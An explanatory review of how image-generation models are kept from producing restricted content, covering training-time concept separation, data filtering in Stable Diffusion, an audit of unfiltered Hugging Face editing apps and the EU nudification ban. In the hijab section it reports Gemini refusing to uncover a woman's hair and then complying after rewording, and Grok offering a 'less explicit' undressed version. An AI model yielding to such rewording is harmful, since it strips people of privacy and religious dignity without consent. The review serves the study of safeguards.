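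These experiments all used simple synthetic images, so the numbers don't carry over to photographs. But the difference between combinations and values still matters for filtering. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that large models are trained on so many basic concepts that much of what is new to them is closer to a new combination of those concepts than to a new concept.

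Nudity is probably a mixture of the two, since pictures of swimwear and marble statues already show much of what a nude contains. A developer could filter those out too, but the filter was supposed to keep such related images in the training data.

### Learning the concept in a detachable branch

Filtering out an image because of one thing it shows also discards everything else in it. A photograph of a weapon, for example, is also useful for learning about light, shadow and metal. To avoid this loss, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep the restricted images in training in *Pristine Models*, but try to confine what the model learns about the restricted concept to a part that the developer can remove.

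They replace each attention layer with three branches, each with its own weights. A safe branch learns the identity of permitted objects, an unsafe branch learns the identity of restricted ones, and a shared branch learns everything else, such as colour, material, pose and background. For each training image, the shared branch works together with one of the other two. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of the image, the layer updates it as

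$$h \leftarrow h + \Delta h_{\text{shared}} + \Delta h_{\text{safe or unsafe}} .$$

A language model splits every caption into one text for each branch. If teapots are restricted, the caption "a bronze teapot on a wooden table" becomes "a teapot" for the unsafe branch and "an object made of bronze on a wooden table" for the shared branch. The image model encodes the two texts separately, so the word "teapot" can't influence the encoding of the shared text. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch.

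Sundara Rajan and colleagues first illustrate this with handwritten digits. The permitted digits, 0 to 4, are always thin, while the restricted digits, 5 to 9, may be thin or thick. For a thick 9, the unsafe branch receives "a digit 9" and the shared branch receives "a thick digit". After they removed the unsafe branch, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, but it did not draw 5 to 9. It had learned thickness from the restricted digits and applied it to the permitted ones. The same ability to combine concepts makes filtering unreliable, but here it lets the model keep the harmless concept of thickness.

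### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The permitted classes were 131 kinds of dog and related subjects, such as wolves and foxes, and the other 869 were restricted. The researchers trained MMJiT, a recent type of diffusion transformer, in three ways: on all the images, on the permitted images only, and with the three branches. They then repeated the experiment with 150 randomly chosen permitted classes. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the requested class, as a share of pictures:

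| Training | Dogs permitted: permitted classes | Dogs permitted: restricted classes | Random split: permitted classes | Random split: restricted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Permitted images only | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Pristine | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

When dogs were permitted, the Pristine model suppressed the restricted classes as effectively as filtering did and generated the permitted classes better than either of the other models. When the prompt described a restricted object without naming it, the model trained on everything generated the object in 40% of images. The Pristine model did so in 6% and often generated a dog instead.

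The separation also held when the unsafe branch replaced the safe one. The model then drew restricted classes 62% of the time and almost never drew permitted ones, so the unsafe branch seems to contain most of what distinguishes the restricted classes.

The random split is a harder test and more relevant to neighbouring concepts. In the first split, nearly all the dogs are on the same side, so few permitted classes have a close relative among the restricted ones. In the random split, the golden retriever is permitted but the Labrador is restricted. The Pristine model still did better than the model trained only on permitted images, but it scored well below the one trained on everything (0.39 compared with 0.57). Separating a concept from its close relatives appears to reduce performance even when it is done during training.

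The gain in accuracy also depends on the architecture. With the older Stable Diffusion design, the Pristine model recognizably drew 81% of the permitted classes, about the same as the models trained on permitted images only (80%) and on all images (82%). But its pictures matched their full captions better than the filtered model's did, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.48.

On the same older design, the researchers compared their approach with methods that remove concepts after training. UCE reduced accuracy for restricted classes to 0.07 and kept 0.79 for permitted ones, close to the Pristine model's 0.00 and 0.81, but its score for matching the full caption was 0.31, less than half the Pristine model's. SAFREE did worse than UCE on both accuracy measures, with 0.28 for restricted classes and 0.73 for permitted ones. Removing 869 classes at once is an extreme task for these methods, so the comparison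 is weak evidence of how well they remove only one.

### Who decides what is shared

How the captions are split determines what the model keeps. To test this, the researchers asked the models for pictures of dogs made of materials such as bronze and moss, which were common among the restricted classes but rare among dogs. They then scored each model's pictures by their similarity to reference pictures from a stronger model. The model trained only on permitted images scored 0.69, the Pristine model 0.74 and the model trained on everything 0.77. In a separate comparison, moving the material from the shared text to the restricted text lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.68.

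A developer can therefore choose which properties to keep, but has to make that choice for every restricted concept. The choice is fairly easy for a teapot because it is an object with a name. But removing the word "nude" from a caption leaves a description of a person in a pose. The shared branch would then learn about people from pictures of nudes and might learn their bare skin as part of "person". Sundara Rajan and colleagues mention adult material as a possible use but don't test it.

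### Larger datasets and remaining limits

The method was less thorough on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. These images often have no single main subject, so the researchers used only a shared branch and an unsafe one. They restricted eleven categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters, children, dogs and jeans, which together appeared in about 38% of the images.

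When prompted for restricted content, the model trained on everything produced it in 56.4% of pictures, the Pristine model in 13.3%, and the model trained only on permitted images in 5.9%. On one test of how well pictures match permitted prompts, the three models scored 84.2, 82.3 and 79.3. The Pristine model therefore recovered more than half of the score lost through filtering but produced restricted content more than twice as often as the filtered model.

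These rates may be too low because the program that judged the pictures had instructions to reject malformed or unconvincing examples, so it might not have counted a crude but recognizable weapon. Even the filtered model sometimes produced restricted content, probably because the filter had missed some images or the model had combined what it learned from other images.

The method also requires the developer to know the restricted concepts before training and to find the images that show them. If a concept becomes a concern later, the developer still needs one of the removal methods for finished models. Adding the branches to a finished model and retraining it on all the data also reduced restricted-class accuracy to 0.00, with 0.86 for permitted classes, but full retraining gives up the main advantage of editing a finished model.

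For an open-weight release, the developer can publish the model without the unsafe branch, so users have nothing to reattach. But the shared branch and the layers outside the attention branches also learned from restricted images, and may contain traces that help the model relearn a restricted concept. The researchers did not test this, although their model trained only on permitted images could serve as the control in a relearning test.

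Their definition of success also allows the model to keep many parts of the concept. For Batman, they want to suppress the recognizable combination of mask, cape and suit, while the model keeps each of the three. This is reasonable for a character, whose parts are harmless and useful elsewhere, but a user may be able to put some of them back together.

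## What deployed image systems show

Someone who tests a public image service sees only its output. The company may have filtered the training data, edited the finished model, screened the prompt or checked the picture before showing it, and the result can look the same in each case. If the model draws nudity for a share $m$ of requests and the filters miss a share $f$ of those pictures, the tester sees nudity in a share $mf$ of requests. A result of 1% could mean that the model draws nudity every time and the filters miss 1% of those pictures, or that the model draws nudity 1% of the time and there is no filter.

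If an image system produces a nude picture, its model can generate one, but a refusal reveals little about what the model has learned. Open-weight models and tools without filters are more informative because users see the model's unfiltered output.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, about three months after the first version, this time with adult content filtered out of the training images. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that an open model couldn't include both children and sexual content, so one had to be removed. Creţu and colleagues later tested filtering out children instead. Mostaque also said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing what it has learned. OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's data for the same reason.

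Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. It also reports that the filter had removed so many images of people that users had to work harder to get good pictures of them.

The filter's cut-off helps explain the loss. Microsoft, which offers version 2.1 on its cloud service, gives the cut-off as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and calls it conservative. That figure is presumably for the original filter, since Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1. If the score is a probability, the original filter would have discarded a beach photograph that the detector rated 85% likely to be harmless.

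For version 2.1, the company trained the model further on data from the looser filter, which still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer other images. The company reported better anatomy and hands, which supports its explanation, but it also lists more data and more training among the changes, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI's comparison of two GLIDE models is better evidence that filtering changes how a model draws people, because OpenAI trained both with the same settings.

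Filtering didn't eliminate nudity either. In Koma and colleagues' tests, version 2.1 still produced it in more than half of the pictures when prompted. Those tests didn't include version 2.0, whose stricter filter may have worked better.

Version 2.0 also shows how easily outsiders can mistake the cause of a change. Users noticed that the name of Greg Rutkowski, an artist known for his work on games, no longer produced his style. Some suspected that Stability AI had blocked artists' names or deleted their work. The Decoder reports that Mostaque denied both and attributed the change to the text encoder. He said the first version had used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data contained many artists and celebrities, while the data for its replacement did not. If he was right, the denoising network may still have learned Rutkowski's style from his pictures, but users could no longer get it by using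 his name, which would look to them just like concept removal.

The new text encoder could also have changed how the model drew people. Stability AI, which knew what it had removed, blamed the filter, but nobody outside the company could have checked this from the pictures alone.

### Faulty bodies in Stable Diffusion 3

In June 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open model with two billion parameters. In its launch material, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company promised that the model would overcome many of the usual faults in hands and faces. Users soon posted pictures of people with three legs, or with arms that merged into their legs, according to Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans*. The prompts could be ordinary; one picture in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) was supposed to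 show a woman lying on a beach.

A popular explanation was that Stability AI had filtered out the nudes that would have taught the model anatomy. Xataka On's *The ‘Compact’ Version of Stable Diffusion 3 Is Here* presents this only as a possible cause. It is plausible given what the company had said about version 2.0, but the problem with that version was too few images of people in general. A filter that removes only nudes might do much less harm.

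The model's architecture could also be the cause. NVIDIA, which distributes a version of the model, notes that the architecture is new and combines a diffusion transformer with flow matching. The model was also one of several sizes in its series, and a different size might have drawn bodies better. An edit to the finished model could also have made it worse at drawing people, as happened in the experiments on nudity removal. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same model on unfiltered data and compare the two.

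The posted pictures also can't show how common the fault was, because people share the strangest results. Koma and colleagues still found nudity in the model's output after applying a removal method, so Stability AI's filtering hadn't eliminated it. If the filtering did cause the faulty bodies, it damaged a related concept, human anatomy, without removing nudity.

Outsiders can rarely answer such questions unless the developer describes the training data. OpenAI and Stability AI did so, at least in part, for DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, but the makers of FLUX.1 [dev] did not. In Koma and colleagues' tests, FLUX produced nudity less than half as often as Stable Diffusion 1.4, even before any concept removal. This could be because its makers filtered the data or edited the model, or because its different text encoder responds differently to the prompts, and the pictures are consistent with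 all three explanations.

### Image editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. It also hosts Spaces, small applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of these applications by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026).

Bouchaud and Semenzin first looked for filters. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. About 3% checked the output, mostly with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method can miss protections outside the Space's own code, such as a filter run by another company whose service the Space calls. They acknowledge that the language model may also have misread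 some of the code.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested whether the models could generate nudity, since an unfiltered Space would do little harm if its model couldn't. They gave an AI-generated picture of a woman to the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, and asked in plain words for an undressed version. Seven of the nine produced one without any attempt to get around safeguards, so those models clearly had the ability. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. A filter could account for the whole difference, so the refusals don't show that their image models are less able to generate nudity.

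The result also doesn't show where the seven models learned about nudity. The original developers may have left nude images in the training data, or someone may have added them later by fine-tuning. And nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole platform, which hosts 2.9 million.

Most people who built Spaces had apparently never added a filter. The usual objection to filters on open-weight models is that users can leave them out, but that doesn't explain the audit's results, because a Space runs on a server and an ordinary visitor can't switch off its filter. Someone with technical skill could still copy the model and run it elsewhere, but many visitors use a Space because they don't want to do that.

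To find out what visitors ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual. Of these, 83%, or roughly 650, were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people in those pictures were women. The target was a minor in 6.7% of the sexual requests.

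Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content. But the figure is a share of requests rather than people, and they didn't record who sent each request, to protect privacy. Someone who gets an error message may well reword the request and try again, so a few persistent visitors could have raised the figure.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent. Two days after the audit appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking the company how it had reviewed image-editing Spaces before they became public. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such content. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026), the project's web page, reports that the prototype identified some Spaces that could. A platform could use such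 a test to find dangerous tools without knowing how their models work or what data they were trained on.

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports that Apple and Google have begun to remove phone apps that advertise undressing. But an ordinary face-swapping app can also turn a clothed picture of someone into a sexual one, however it is advertised.

### Hijabs, habits and dresses

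On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a test of which image edits AI assistants accept or refuse. It asked four assistants to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first refused, saying that the woman hadn't consented, but uncovered her hair after the request was reworded. Claude can't edit images and said that it wouldn't have removed the hijab anyway.

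The Guardian also asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both refused. The SmarterArticles blog post *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) gives more detail. ChatGPT's explanation was that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. Grok refused to remove the dress but offered a "less explicit version", which might show the woman in underwear. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, as did Gemini, although the turban required rewording the prompt.

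The services thus drew the category's boundary at exposure of the body, and Grok's offer suggests that even this boundary was negotiable. The category could just as defensibly include removing a hijab. ChatGPT later acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice if she wears one. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that removing a hijab may not clearly break a platform's rules but is still harmful.

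These few exchanges are too small a sample to show how often each assistant refuses. When Arab News ran a similar test, Gemini complied, as did ChatGPT and Grok. The assistants' explanations are also weak evidence of how the services work, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for a refusal without access to the rule or filter that caused it.

However, the test does reveal a limit of concept removal. To prevent hijab removal by changing the model's knowledge, a developer would have to make the model unable to draw women with uncovered hair, which nobody wants. The harm comes from what the edit does to a particular woman, and the edited picture may look exactly like an ordinary portrait of someone else, so the service has to compare it with the original or examine the request to recognize the harm.

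A model that can't draw nudity can't be used to undress anyone, but it also can't make nudes that nobody objects to. TRUST can remove some combinations of concepts while keeping each concept on its own, but the combination has to be described in words. Nudity without consent is hard to target this way because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

### What the European ban covers

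*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the European Union's AI Act to ban "nudification" systems, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the immediate background to the ban, a flood of sexualized pictures of women and girls on X after Grok gained image editing in late December 2025.

The ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of such a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible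 result that requires no "significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

The regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, define the category far more precisely than most research on nudity removal does. They list intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Hair isn't on the list, so removing a hijab isn't covered. Neither is a realistic picture of someone in underwear, unless it shows sexual activity. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) mentions a recent case involving AI-generated pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. Those pictures would therefore probably fall outside the ban.

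Soares also quotes Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, who objects that the meaning of "intimate" varies between cultures and even individuals. Semenzin, who co-wrote the audit, raised the case of the hijab with Soares in June, months before the Guardian's test.

The recital's exceptions include many categories related to nudity. They cover artistic nudes that aren't realistic, medical and clothes-fitting applications that have the person's consent, and nudes of people who don't exist. A model with no concept of nudity therefore couldn't make many images that the law allows.

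A model that has the concept couldn't follow the law by looking at the picture alone either, because two identical pictures could differ in legality if one person had agreed and the other hadn't. The recital therefore requires systems intended to make intimate material to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Child sexual abuse material is different, since what makes it illegal is mostly visible in the picture. Removing a model's ability to produce it would fit the ban much more closely, although Creţu and colleagues' results suggest how difficult this is.

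### Whether the model itself has to change

The recital lists safeguards that a provider could use:

- data cleaning
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and output controls
- guardrails that check prompts while the system runs
- content classification and filtering
- usage restrictions
- detection of abuse
- procedures for reporting material and acting on the reports

None of these measures is compulsory, and none requires the model to lack the concept. Data cleaning comes closest because it can keep nudity out of what the model learns, though often not completely. Refusal training changes a model's behaviour and may leave its knowledge intact. The other measures mostly control what people can request and receive. The list omits concept removal and unlearning, but it isn't exhaustive, so a provider could presumably offer them as safeguards too.

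The recital also states that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that the ban concerns a system's purpose and use, "not the technology itself".

The safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The regulation gives no percentage, so the choice of test is important. In pictures from the same edited models, people found nudity several times as often as NudeNet did. A provider that relied on NudeNet's count could greatly overestimate how well its safeguards work.

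The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, but in June only eight member states had named an authority to do so. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. These companies control access to the apps and can act without changing any model.

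How the ban applies to open-weight models depends largely on the phrase "significant technical modification", which neither its articles nor the recital defines. Someone running an image model at home can easily leave out the safety checker. If authorities consider that a minor change, a provider whose only safeguard is the checker could break the ban, and would have a strong reason to clean the training data or edit the weights. Authorities might count fine-tuning as significant, because it requires new pictures and more work. The provider would then have to remove the model's own ability to generate nudity, but would not have to prevent users from restoring it through further training. That is a much lower standard than Creţu and colleagues', under which restoring the ability should take about as much effort as training a new model.
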